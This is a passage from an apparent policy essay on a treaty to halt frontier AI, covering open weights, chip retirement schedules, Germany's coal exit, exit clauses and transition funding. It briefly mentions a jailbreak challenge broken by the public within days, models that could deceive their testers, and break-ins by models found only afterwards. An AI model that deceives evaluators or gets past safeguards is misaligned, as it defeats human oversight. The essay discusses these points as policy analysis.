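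Searching for copies would not work well either, because someone hiding a model could train it a little further or store its weights less precisely. Either change produces a different file that performs almost as well.

Under MIRI's draft, a small company or a criminal group could run DeepSeek-V3 without breaking any rule on chips. The draft would let anyone keep 16 H100s unmonitored, and these have 1,280 gigabytes of memory between them. The model's 671 billion weights fill 671 gigabytes at one byte each. Scher and colleagues accept that it isn't feasible to stop people from using such models, and would limit only their post-training.

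A treaty could still make these models less convenient to use. Governments could order the big cloud companies and model-hosting sites to stop offering them, which would keep most businesses and many casual users from using them. It would do little to stop a determined attacker, who needs only one copy.

Released weights are more like carbon already in the air than oil still in the ground. They cannot be recalled, so the only option is to adapt, such as by repairing software and having DNA suppliers screen orders. It also makes sense to ban further releases of frontier weights from the day governments sign, because developers who see a ban coming might publish theirs first. Before withdrawing a closed model, inspectors should check whether an equally capable open one is available, because if it is, the withdrawal will mostly affect people who obey the law.

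### A schedule for letting chips run down

Chips are the part of the existing stock that a treaty could most realistically phase out. Suppose the parties add none and retire a fixed share r each year. The share left after t years is (1 − r)^t. If r is 15%, half the stock remains when

0.85^t = 0.5, so t = ln 0.5 / ln 0.85 ≈ 4.3 years.

The 15% is an assumption. It implies that the average chip lasts another 6.7 years, and the evidence on whether that is realistic is mixed. Scher and colleagues say AI chips typically work for only a few years. The large cloud companies write off the cost of their servers over about five or six years. But Google said in 2025 that it was still fully using AI chips that were seven or eight years old.

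Breakdowns alone would probably retire fewer than 15% of chips a year. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. If each fault had destroyed a chip, the loss would have been about 9% a year, but some of those chips must have been returned to service.

Owners usually replace chips because newer ones do the same work for less money and electricity, not because the old ones have failed. A ban on new chips would remove that reason. Havana's drivers kept American cars from the 1950s running for decades because they could not easily buy new ones, and data centre owners would have the same incentive to repair old chips. A 15% rate is therefore unlikely unless the treaty requires it.

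How soon existing chips retire also depends on their age. Epoch AI estimates that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which implies that about 62% of it was less than a year old. If every chip lasted exactly five years, hardly any would retire at first, and most would retire around the same time near the end of that period.

| Assumption | Left after 3 years | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Half gone after |
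|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% retire each year | 75% | 62% | 39% | 7.3 years |
| 15% retire each year | 61% | 44% | 20% | 4.3 years |
| 25% retire each year | 42% | 24% | 6% | 2.4 years |
| Every chip lasts five years, after 2.6-fold yearly growth | 86% | None | None | 4.3 years |

Two of these assumptions give the same halfway date but very different treaties. A steady 15% cut gives governments early evidence that everyone is complying. If governments wait for chips to wear out, they see almost no change for three years and then lose nearly everything in the next two, which would tempt them to abandon the agreement just before it took effect.

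The amount of AI available could grow even as the number of chips falls. If better software let each chip do 18% more work a year, it would cancel the 15% annual reduction in chips (1 / 0.85 ≈ 1.18). Running costs have been falling much faster than that, so people might have more AI available in year five than at the start. A drafter who wants to reduce AI use would need to set a far higher rate.

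The schedule does more to limit training. In Gan's model, the time to respond to cheating shrinks as chips accumulate, so it would probably grow if the number of chips fell. A country that left the treaty after 4.3 years would also need twice as long to complete a given training run, unless its methods had improved.

On this schedule, at 15% a year, the committed use of existing chips is roughly 1 / 0.15, or about 6.7 years of computing at today's level. If running today's stock for a year carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, and that chance fell in proportion to the number of chips, the total chance would be about 0.7%, compared with 2% for 20 years at today's level. Both assumptions are invented, and the second may well be wrong, because a dangerous model might need only a few chips.

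### What Germany's coal exit can teach

Germany's phase-out of coal power is one of the best examples of a planned closure. The government first set up a commission of companies, unions, environmental groups and coal regions, which recommended an end date of 2038 at the latest. In 2020, parliament passed a law that reduces coal capacity in steps, to about 30 gigawatts by the end of 2022, 17 by 2030 and none by the end of 2038.

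The law treats the two kinds of coal differently. Lignite, a soft brown coal, is burned in power stations next to the large mines it comes from, and two companies own most of the mines and power stations. The government negotiated a closing date for each unit and agreed to pay the companies €4.35 billion, with €2.6 billion going to RWE and €1.75 billion to LEAG. In return, the companies gave up their right to sue. The European Commission doubted that the payments were as low as they could be, and took until December 2023 to approve RWE's share.

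Hard coal plants had more owners, so the government held auctions. Each owner named the payment it wanted for closing, and the regulator ranked the bids by cost per tonne of CO2 avoided. It also set a maximum price, which fell in later rounds. In the first auction, in 2020, it bought out 11 plants with a combined 4.8 gigawatts for about €317 million. The average was €66,000 per megawatt, well below the maximum of €165,000. One winner was Moorburg, a Hamburg power station that had cost about €3 billion and opened only five years before.

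Several later auctions attracted too few bids, probably in part because high electricity prices had made the remaining plants worth running. When bids fall short, the law allows the regulator to order plants to close without payment, generally starting with the oldest, so an owner who doesn't bid risks getting nothing.

The programme also included up to €40 billion for coal regions until 2038, and payments to older workers who lost their jobs before they could draw a pension. These sums are much larger than the payments to the power companies.

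The results are mixed but fairly good. Coal supplied about 28% of Germany's electricity in 2019 and a little over a fifth in 2024. The law wasn't the only cause of the decline, since carbon prices rose and wind and solar power grew over the same period. In 2022, after Russia cut gas supplies, the government temporarily brought back some retired and reserve coal plants. But it also agreed with RWE to end the company's lignite power by 2030, eight years early.

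Some of these methods would suit data centres:

- **Closing dates for named sites.** There are few large data centres, so a treaty could list them with a date for each, as the German law does for lignite units. Anyone could then check whether a site had closed.
- **Auctions for chips.** One H100 is much like another, so an inspectorate could ask owners what they would accept for destroying theirs. It should rank bids by cost per unit of computing power, or owners would offer mainly old chips that they were about to scrap.
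- **A falling price and compulsory closure.** Owners have a reason to sell early if the maximum payment drops each year and those who hold out may get nothing.

Buying out chips would cost far more than buying out coal plants did. A megawatt supports about 670 H100s at 1.5 kilowatts each, and that many cost around $21 million in 2025, roughly 300 times the average price per megawatt in Germany's first auction. Many of the coal plants were losing money, whereas a freeze on new chips would make existing ones more valuable. Retiring 15% of a million H100s at their 2025 price would cost about $4.7 billion, close to what Germany is paying its lignite companies, and there are many millions of such chips. An agreement would have to rely mainly on compulsory retirement dates, with auctions deciding who goes first.

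Auctions would be a bad way to retire models. A developer with only one frontier model could ask for most of the company's value, and others might train dangerous models to be paid for giving them up. Developers should get no compensation for withdrawing a model for safety reasons, just as a carmaker gets none for recalling a car with faulty brakes.

Germany's reserve plants are also a poor model for AI. They were useful in 2022 because the government could restart them within months, but a country that wanted to break the treaty could do the same with a warehouse of retired chips. Selling the chips abroad would be no better, because the buyers could use them. Closing a German coal plant similarly frees emission permits that companies elsewhere in Europe can use, so the law provides for Germany to cancel permits. The AI equivalent is to destroy the chips. MIRI's draft counts broken chips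 as working ones until inspectors have certified their destruction.

### Clauses for a moderate second pillar

A drafter who accepted these arguments would leave most models in service, retire chips on a fixed schedule and keep a power to withdraw the worst models. The text might read as follows, with illustrative numbers:

1. Each party shall register its AI chips, except those in groups of 16 H100s or fewer. Each year it shall destroy, under inspection, chips that provide at least 15% of the computing power on its register at the start of that year.
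2. No party shall produce or import AI chips, except to replace chips in services that the inspectorate has listed as essential.
3. If tests or incidents show that a model may cause serious harm, the inspectorate may order its withdrawal. The developer has 30 days to repair the model, during which nobody may run it except for testing.
4. A withdrawal order covers internal, military and government use, and all copies under the party's control.
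5. From the date of signature, no party shall permit the release of weights of any model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP.

Chip companies would oppose the second clause most strongly because it would end most of their AI business, while the first would let data-centre owners run down what they have already bought. A softer version would allow new chips with up to half the computing power destroyed each year, so the stock would shrink by as little as 7.5% a year instead of 15%.

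Applied literally, "richer producers first" would require the United States to start retiring chips before China, and the US government would almost certainly refuse to give up its lead that way. A more realistic version would have both countries start together and let countries with few chips begin years later.

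## Deciding whether and how the restrictions end

A fossil fuel treaty doesn't need an expiry clause, because a tonne of coal burned in 2060 will warm the planet about as much as a tonne burned today. A country that closes a mine under the treaty therefore has no reason to expect to reopen it. The regular reviews would only change how fast production falls.

A model that is too dangerous to train now might be safe to train later, if researchers learn how to control it. Most people who want to halt frontier AI therefore want a pause until that happens, while a few want certain systems never to exist. An AI agreement needs a clause that settles whether and how its restrictions end, and the fossil fuel documents offer no template for one.

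### Who wants a pause and who wants a permanent ban

The best-known demand is in a statement that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably.

Signatories of the superintelligence statement disagree about what it means. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. It also quotes the actor Stephen Fry, who sees no need to pursue superintelligence at all, and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, who calls creating it immoral and unnecessary. Another signatory wrote in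 *Stuff* that the statement was a call for a global ban, not a temporary pause. Such ambiguity helps a petition collect signatures, but a treaty must make clear whether companies will ever be allowed to resume development.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes the most absolute case for a permanent ban. SciTechDaily quotes Yampolskiy's view that no safe design for superintelligence is possible, and Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* relies on the same work. If Yampolskiy is right, nobody could ever meet a safety condition, so a pause that depended on one would never end if it were applied honestly.

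Nobody has established that superintelligence cannot be controlled. Anthony Aguirre compares a person controlling it to a fern controlling General Motors, but he admits in *Keep the Future Human* that the formal results on control are less thorough than proofs in pure mathematics. The essay's last chapter, *The choice before us*, leaves open the option of developing such AI if there are strong safety guarantees and a global dialogue, although Finke cites Aguirre as someone who would never develop certain AI.

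Sanders and Casar's bill combines the two aims. Its ban on superintelligence would be permanent, while its pause on other advanced AI would last only until a new regulator had written safety rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). That condition is weak because the regulator could finish the rules within a year, before anyone had learned how to control a more capable model.

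Other proposals would only slow development. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan by Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four co-authors to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a year. A treaty with that aim would need a schedule of rising limits from the start.

### How earlier treaties end

Finke (July 2026) examines what should end an AI agreement that caps training compute. Finke uses *relaxation condition* to mean a condition that, once met, allows the parties to raise the cap. Raising the cap far enough would effectively end the agreement.

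Finke surveyed eight agreements:

- the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons;
- the START treaty on nuclear arsenals and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty;
- the Washington Naval Treaty;
- the Biological Weapons Convention;
- the Paris Agreement;
- the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, taken together with its Montreal Protocol.

None of them includes criteria for ending the treaty entirely. They mostly cover what happens when a country wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its goal. This is understandable, because nobody expects biological weapons, for example, to become safe. An AI pause is unusual because it restricts something its members may later want.

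Several of these treaties let a country leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, saying that the treaty hindered its defence against terrorists and rogue states. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many members still don't accept that the withdrawal was valid. No country has left the Biological Weapons Convention, but President Boris Yeltsin admitted that Russia had violated it while still a member.

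### Testing the possible conditions

Finke proposes four tests for a relaxation condition and ranks them. The first, *accuracy*, means that the condition is met only when the risk has really been dealt with, even if companies try to game it. The second, *preservation of sovereignty*, means that a government keeps a plausible way out if it changes its mind. The third, *verifiability*, means that everyone can tell whether the condition has been met. The fourth, *precedent*, means that a similar condition has worked before.

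| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed term | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Progress in preparedness, such as expert consensus | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
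| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Conditions written later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

These grades are Finke's judgements, and the paper's text rates the precedent for having no condition as low instead of medium.

**No condition.** If the treaty sets no condition for ending the ban, the parties can still end it by unanimous consent, as the general law of treaties allows for any treaty. A country may also be able to leave after a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks the most likely such change is an outsider gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members. But the law requires a change that the parties did not foresee, and negotiators would certainly have discussed this possibility. The main drawback of setting no condition is that a single country could block a restart for selfish reasons after the danger had passed.

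**A fixed term.** *A Narrow Path*, a plan to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. A fixed end date is unambiguous, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe. Developers who expected the treaty to lapse could also prepare to increase training sharply on the day it did.

The value of waiting depends on what people learn in the meantime, which *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) puts into a formula. Suppose the AI already in use adds w to the total hazard each month, and safety research shrinks the hazard at a rate of m a month. A pause of d months then adds

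w × (1 − e^(−md)) / m

while it lasts. If the research still protects people after the restart, the hazard that remains, H, falls to H × e^(−md). The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−total hazard).

With invented values of H = 0.2 and w = 0.001, the chance of catastrophe without a pause is about 18%. A two-year pause with m = 0.05 reduces it to about 7%. If research achieves nothing, the same pause raises the chance from 18% to 20%, because people are exposed to existing AI for two more years. A pause therefore needs a well-funded safety research programme, though strict limits on training may make some of that research harder.

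**Withdrawal.** A right to leave preserves sovereignty best but is the least accurate test of whether the restrictions should end, since a government may leave because it is losing money or wants a military advantage. It works better as a safeguard than as the main way to end a pause.

Governments could rely on expert consensus to decide whether to end the restrictions. A council of scientists could estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the treaty. But governments might reject its answer if they cared more about unemployment or were willing to take more risk. The council could instead judge narrower questions, such as whether developers can prove that a model will never produce certain outputs.

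Even narrow tests can mislead. Finke describes a safeguard that paid testers attacked for about 3,000 hours without finding a way to get harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have raised its cap too early.

Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation asks how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without first building it, according to the Marketing AI Institute. Raising the cap in small steps would partly answer him, because researchers could test each new group of models before the next increase. But good results from models too weak to deceive their testers are poor evidence that models capable of deceiving them are safe.

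The October 2025 statement makes public support a condition, which Finke doesn't. An accompanying poll found that 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, while 5% supported the present unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% didn't want a race to superintelligence. That overstates the result, because someone can want regulation and still want their country to win. Poll results also depend on how the questions are worded, and a Chinese poll would be hard to trust. A vote in each national legislature would be easier to verify, though it is only a rough guide to public opinion.

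**No incidents.** One database lists 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. A group that wanted to keep the ban could cause incidents on purpose, while companies that wanted it lifted could avoid looking for them. Anthropic found its models' break-ins only when it went back through its records, so Finke's high grade for verifiability seems generous. A few years without incidents from restricted models would also be weak evidence that stronger ones are safe.

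Scher and colleagues suggest that conditions for lifting restrictions could include an internationally monitored AI project and a safety field with a years-long record of success. A single project would remove much of the pressure to race. But its members would have to agree on who controlled it, and any state whose participation was required for a restart could block it by staying out. Ball thinks that giving a group of governments sole control would be the worst way to build superintelligence.

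### A five-year term and its default

Finke recommends waiting to write the conditions for relaxing the restrictions. The model is the Vienna Convention, under which countries agreed in 1985 to study damage to the ozone layer and two years later adopted the Montreal Protocol's binding limits. AI develops faster, so Finke would impose the limits at once and postpone only the decision on how to relax them.

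The agreement would last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the restrictions, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

Learning before deciding is a good idea, but the default seems wrong for anyone who takes the risk of extinction seriously. The restrictions end unless countries agree to extend them, so a country that wanted to restart could reject every proposed condition and wait for the term to run out. The MIRI draft agreement has the opposite default. It has no end date, its members review it every three years, and its limits stay in place unless the United States and China both accept a change. This makes the agreement harder to escape, but countries would probably be less willing to sign it.

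Five years may also be too long to maintain mutual trust if countries keep adding chips, since in Gan's example deterring cheating became too expensive after 18.9 months.

### Whether four months' notice is enough

Finke would let a country withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. This period is meant to protect members if a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and begins building a data centre for them. Developers have built a frontier data centre in as little as four months, so a member that gave notice when construction started would be free to train by the time the outsider was ready. Four months is fairly short historically, at the 28th percentile of notice periods across 86 agreements in one study. Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

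This calculation addresses the risk from a country outside the agreement, but members also face a risk from a country that leaves it. That country may already have its data centres, and with 100,000 H100s it could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP 117 days after leaving. Even if it obeyed the rules until its last day as a member, the others would have under eight months from the first notice to the end of that run.

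Whether four months' notice is enough depends on which country leaves. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If China gave notice, the United States could prepare its own restart and would probably stay ahead, but if the United States gave notice, China would restart about seven months behind. The Chinese government would therefore have good reason to reject a four-month clause, or to prepare secretly in case the Americans used it.

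The MIRI draft agreement would require a country to give 12 months' notice before leaving, and to hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment before it left. Other countries could still take action against it afterwards, including military action as a last resort. These terms would protect the remaining members much better, but a government that believed its survival was at stake might refuse to comply, and Scher and colleagues admit that sanctions did not stop North Korea.

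Physical controls would be more reliable than any notice period. Scher and colleagues mention chips that need regular approval from several governments to keep working, and switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips. Both would need more development and would require a country to accept that a rival could shut down its data centres.

Finke's outsider threatens all the members, so they could respond together instead of leaving one by one. A drafter could therefore combine a long notice period with a fast joint procedure:

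1. The limits on training have no expiry date. The parties shall review them every year.
2. Within two years, a scientific council shall propose tests that developers must pass before the parties raise any limit. No member of the council may have a financial interest in an AI developer.
3. After developers have passed the tests, the parties may raise the limit by up to a factor of ten. They shall wait at least a year before raising it again.
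4. A party may withdraw with 12 months' notice. Before it leaves, it shall destroy its registered AI chips or transfer them to the inspectorate's control.
5. If a non-party is likely to exceed the limits, the parties shall meet within 14 days to agree on a joint response.

The joint response could begin with export controls and sanctions, and include a higher cap only if those failed.

### What a possible restart does to chips and staff

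The clause on ending the restrictions would affect behaviour from the first day. A company that expected to train again in five years would keep its data centres in good condition, collect training data and design the models it planned to build. It would also keep its best researchers, perhaps by moving them to safety work. Some of this preparation would be useful, but it would also make the treaty easier to break or leave.

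The second pillar would therefore conflict with a short pause. If each country destroyed 15% of its remaining chips each year, 44% would be left after five years, and companies would ask why they had to destroy equipment they might soon be allowed to use. Governments could answer that a smaller stock would slow the restart and give inspectors more time. Under a permanent ban, governments could close the largest training sites, convert them to other computing where possible, and delete the weights of withdrawn models.

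The choice matters even more for staff. A German coal miner knows that coal power will end by 2038 at the latest and can plan around that date. Under a five-year pause with a possible two-year extension, an AI researcher who was 30 at the start might not know until 37 whether to change careers. A government would have to decide whether to pay for that researcher's retraining or pay the company to keep the job open.

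## Drafting the third pillar: who is owed support and who pays

Lempriere (2026), in *Q&A*, traces the idea of a just transition to the 1980s, when American labour unions allied with environmental justice groups to protect workers and communities as governments cleaned up polluting industries. Csanadi and Helmeci (2025), in *The Just Energy Transition Partnership Crossroads*, quote a later demand by South African unions that industrialised countries also pay for the damage their development has done to the atmosphere. The fossil fuel treaty's third pillar takes up both demands, so it has to deal with a miner's lost wages and a poor country's lost chance to get rich from oil.

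An AI agreement would face the same two kinds of claim, plus a third from people who lose their jobs to AI that remains legal.

### What the fossil fuel treaty would offer

For workers, the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative lists retraining, job guarantees, compensation, stronger labour rights, and social protection such as health care, sick pay and cash transfers. It would extend some of this help to people in industrial farming and transport, whose jobs also depend on fossil fuels. National governments would run most of the programmes, while the treaty would set common standards and help poorer countries meet them.

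Some developing countries get more than half of their national budget from fossil fuels, and a few get more than 80%. If they stopped production without another source of income, they would have to close schools and hospitals. The initiative would offer them money, technology and a later deadline. Rich countries that depend on fossil fuels, such as many Gulf states, would also get more time and access to technology, but might not get money.

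Debt makes it harder for a country to stop extracting fossil fuels, because a government that owes dollars needs exports that earn dollars. The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative argued after the Antalya climate talks that many poorer countries are under pressure to expand extraction to pay their creditors. It therefore wants grants instead of loans, and possibly debt cancellation. Even a low-interest loan for a good solar farm adds to a country's debt.

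The best-defined part of the pillar is the Global Transition Fund that Newell and Simms proposed. It would finance clean energy in countries that need help, but would not compensate anyone for revenue lost by leaving oil in the ground. Newell and Simms see "a fine line between compensation and what other countries perceive to be extortion". If one country gets paid for a field it had planned to drill, others have a reason to announce drilling plans of their own. Independent experts would still value each country's reserves so negotiators could compare sacrifices, but the valuation would not entitle a country to payment.

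Newell and Simms would finance the fund with redirected fossil fuel subsidies and perhaps a global carbon tax. They cite an estimate that the subsidies equal 6.5% of world GDP. Much less than that is available to redirect, because the estimate counts untaxed pollution damage as a subsidy. Governments would have to raise that part with a new tax.

An AI fund should copy the rule against paying for lost revenue. Such losses would be even harder to verify for AI than for oil, because geologists can measure an oil field, but any government could claim that it had been about to train a frontier model.

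### Three groups with a claim

A halt would force AI researchers to change jobs or fields, along with many of the people who build data centres and make chips. Their needs differ. A researcher on a very high salary probably has savings and other offers, while an electrician who moved to a small town to wire data centres can find other work, but perhaps not there or at the same wage. Capping the payment to each person would therefore be fairer than replacing a fixed share of everyone's salary.

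Some local governments depend on data centres much as mining towns depend on coal. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of them, expected nearly $900 million in tax from data centres in its 2025 financial year. Much of that comes from a yearly tax on computer equipment, whose taxable value falls quickly with age. If owners stopped buying new chips, the county's revenue would fall before any data centres closed.

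Among exporting countries, Taiwan would lose most, because it manufactures nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. Like a Gulf state, it is rich but dependent on its exports, so it would need time more than money. But Taiwan isn't a member of the United Nations, so a UN fund might be unable to pay or even consult it, and China would object if it joined a treaty as a state. The World Trade Organization avoided this problem by admitting Taiwan as a separate customs territory, and an AI agreement could do the same.

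Investors would also lose money, but they have the weakest claim in this group because they accepted a risk in return for a possible profit.

**People who lose their jobs to AI that the agreement permits.** A first pillar like the one drafted earlier would leave today's models in service, and they would get cheaper to run. Translators, programmers and call-centre workers could go on losing work for years after the halt began. The agreement would not have caused these losses and would probably have reduced them, because more capable models would have replaced more people.

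Writing about a just transition for AI usually focuses on these workers. Most such proposals help people adjust to more AI through retraining, shorter working weeks or taxes on automation. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, has proposed a tax on large companies that replace workers with machines. An agreement to halt frontier AI instead needs to help people whose jobs depend on AI growing. If its drafters copied the usual proposals, the agreement could pay to retrain people for the industry that the first two pillars restrict.

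There is still a good political reason to help this group, because many voters who dislike AI are worried about their own jobs and might resent a treaty that paid AI researchers and ignored everyone else. But it's hard to prove why someone lost a job. For decades, the United States ran a programme for workers who had lost their jobs to foreign trade, and officials had to investigate each group of applicants to establish the cause. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022. National governments would do better to strengthen ordinary unemployment insurance, which doesn't require proof that AI caused the job loss, and to keep the treaty's fund for losses that the treaty causes.

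**Countries asked to forgo frontier AI.** Most countries have never trained a frontier model and have no realistic plan to. They would give up the possibility of training one later, along with whatever their companies and hospitals might have gained from stronger foreign models. Because that loss is uncertain, rich countries will be tempted to offer them nothing.

Malawi has no frontier AI programme to use as leverage in the way Ecuador could threaten to pump its oil. But it could be paid to help enforce the agreement by preventing companies from hiding data centres on its territory and by checking shipments of chips at customs. The agreement would work better if every country did this. Such payments would be easier to justify than payments for not training models that a country was never going to train, and inspectors could confirm that the country had done the work.

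### What peaceful technology could mean for AI

The nuclear NPT's promise of civil technology is in Article IV, which describes the peaceful use of nuclear energy as an inalienable right and calls for members to share equipment, materials and information as fully as possible. Iran has long cited that article to defend its uranium enrichment, which could also produce material for a weapon.

Sharing nuclear technology has helped to spread nuclear weapons at least once. In 1974, India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and the United States had supplied its heavy water. India had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so the test didn't breach it, but supplier countries responded by restricting their nuclear exports.

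They later found a safer way to share. Since 2019, the International Atomic Energy Agency has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, enough to fuel one large power reactor. A country that loses its normal supplier for political reasons can buy fuel there, so it has less need to build its own enrichment plants, which could also produce material for weapons.

Governments and companies have made several proposals for sharing the benefits of AI, nearly all of which assume that AI development continues:

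- In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries build basic AI capacity, including skills, data and affordable computing power.
- China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in 2025, with an emphasis on helping poorer countries. Its developers also release many of the best open-weight models.
- The United States began a programme in 2025 to export complete packages of American chips, models and software to allies.
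- In 2020, researchers at Oxford proposed a "windfall clause", under which an AI company would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits.

A drafter can't simply adopt these, because some would give recipients the means to violate the first pillar. The table compares the main things rich countries could share.

| What is shared | What the recipient gains | What it could spread |
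|---|---|---|
| Use of existing models over the internet | Good AI at once, with no data centre | Output for training other models; the provider can also cut off access |
| Weights of existing models | Independence from the provider | Copies that nobody can recall, with safeguards that users can remove |
| AI chips | Computing power at home for years | The ability to train |
| Computing time in monitored sites | Power to run or adapt models | Hidden training, if monitoring fails |
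| Specialised systems, such as tumour detection | Help with a known problem | Very little |
| Money or debt relief | Whatever the country needs most | Little, if the treaty already limits chip purchases |

The fund could either buy chips for countries or rent computing time for them. At 2025 prices, Guterres's $3 billion would buy about 96,000 H100s, or 1,000 for each of 96 countries. Any of those countries could then reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the same money would rent 1.5 billion chip-hours, equivalent to about 171,000 H100s running for a year. Bought chips would provide more computing over their lifetime, but a country would still have them if it left the treaty. Renting seems better for a halt, as long as the sites are monitored and their network connections are too slow for large training runs.

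Internet access to models is the closest equivalent of the fuel reserve, because the user gets answers while the weights stay with the developer. But this makes the user dependent on the developer. In July 2025, Microsoft cut off a partly Russian-owned Indian oil refiner from its own email and documents because of European sanctions. It restored the service within days, after the refiner went to court. A health ministry that runs its clinics on an American model would have reason to worry about a similar cutoff. The inspectorate could therefore hold a sealed copy of at least one model, which would need excellent security, and run it for countries that lose access through a political dispute.

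Adapting existing models would also be cheap. Suppose Kenya wants to improve an open-weight model's Swahili and train it on local crop diseases. At the price used earlier, the full post-training allowance of 10^23 FLOP costs about $56,000 in chip rental, so a thousand such projects would cost about $56 million, plus staff and data.

The illustrative first pillar would limit this, however, because it caps further training of each existing model at 10^23 FLOP in total. If Kenya used up a model's allowance, Brazil could not adapt the same model to Portuguese. A drafter should let each country start from the original weights with a full allowance, and count all training along any one line of descent toward that allowance. Otherwise the companies that post-train a model first would use up everyone else's share.

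None of this would replace what countries might have gained from a new frontier model, such as better medical research. The offer would have to be generous in other ways, and the history of such offers is a reason for caution.

### What happened to earlier promises

In 2007, Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, offered to leave about 850 million barrels of oil under Yasuní National Park if other countries paid $3.6 billion, around half of what Ecuador expected to earn from the oil. By the time Correa gave up in 2013, Ecuador had received about $13 million, less than 0.4% of what he had asked for. It started pumping there in 2016. Newell and Simms take the episode as a warning that donors are slow to pay such compensation and reluctant to set a precedent. In 2023, Ecuadorians voted in a referendum to stop drilling in that part of the park, although no foreign government had offered to pay them.

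The Just Energy Transition Partnerships were supposed to be more practical. In these deals, rich countries and banks offer money to a country that relies on fossil fuels to help it move to cleaner power. Csanadi and Helmeci describe the four so far, with initial sums of $8.5 billion for South Africa, $20 billion for Indonesia, $15.5 billion for Vietnam and $2.7 billion for Senegal.

The packages are much less generous than these totals suggest. Private banks were supposed to supply half of the money for Indonesia and Vietnam. Most of the public money was loans, and grants made up only 3 or 4% of the packages for South Africa, Indonesia and Vietnam. Programmes for workers depend mostly on grants, because a bank can't expect to profit from retraining a miner.

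The sums were also small compared with the need. International Rivers' *New report* (2026) puts Vietnam's pledge at about 11% of what the country requires, whereas Csanadi and Helmeci put it at 33%. The figures are compatible because the first compares the pledge with the $134.7 billion that Vietnam's entire power plan to 2030 would cost, and the second compares it with the $46.1 billion that the country is thought to need in extra aid and foreign investment.

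South Africa has received more pledges since 2021 but is struggling to use them. Currency's *Why billions in climate finance are still sitting on the sidelines* (2026) reports that donors had allocated about $5.8 billion of nearly $14 billion to projects and programmes, though they had not necessarily paid it all out. Germany had allocated all of its $2.68 billion, while Spain had allocated $3 million of its $2.28 billion. An official in charge of financing said the country had enough capital but too few projects ready for investors. Many towns' finances were also too weak for anyone to lend to them. The World Bank avoided both problems by lending its $1 billion directly to the national government to support reforms.

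Indonesia's partnership has done worst, and no coal plant has closed under it. Daley and Lawrie write in *Why the world's most ambitious coal phase-out deal has failed* that only about $1.1 billion of public money had been paid out by early 2025, against total pledges that later stood at $21.4 billion. The partnership's 50 funding packages use different accounting rules, which makes the money very hard to track. In late 2025, Reuters ran the headline *Indonesia coal power phase-out plan at risk due to stalled international funding*, shortly before the country abandoned the closure of Cirebon-1, the coal plant at the centre of the deal.

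Daley and Lawrie blame the model itself. Closing a coal plant means compensating its owners and then paying for replacement power, and private investors see little profit in that. Both have written for the fossil fuel treaty campaign, so they had reason to find fault with an alternative, but the figures and the failure to close Cirebon-1 support their argument. Politics also did damage when the United States withdrew its pledges to South Africa, Indonesia and Vietnam in March 2025, although Germany then raised its pledge to South Africa by about half.

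The newest attempt is the Belém-Antalya mechanism, which is meant to support just transitions under the UN climate convention. Governments agreed to create it in 2025 but postponed decisions on its functions and financing. At the COP31 talks in Antalya in November 2026, developing countries demanded more than another round of discussions. Kung (2026), in *Developing countries oppose bid to limit just transition mechanism*, reports that the European Union called a new permanent body a "red line" and that Japan opposed new financial arrangements.

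Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *‘Antalya pact’ at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, record that governments adopted a weak decision on just transition, and Carbon Brief calls the results on the mechanism fairly limited or procedural. The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's claim that rich countries blocked the mechanism is therefore a little too strong. The disputes over money and control seem as open as before.

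Rich countries have kept some of their promises. In 2009, they promised to mobilise $100 billion a year for climate action in developing countries by 2020, and they reached that goal two years late. The European Commission's *EU finance for climate action* cites an OECD total of $136.7 billion for 2024, the third year in a row above the goal. A loose definition helped, since the total includes loans that countries must repay and private investment that public money attracted.

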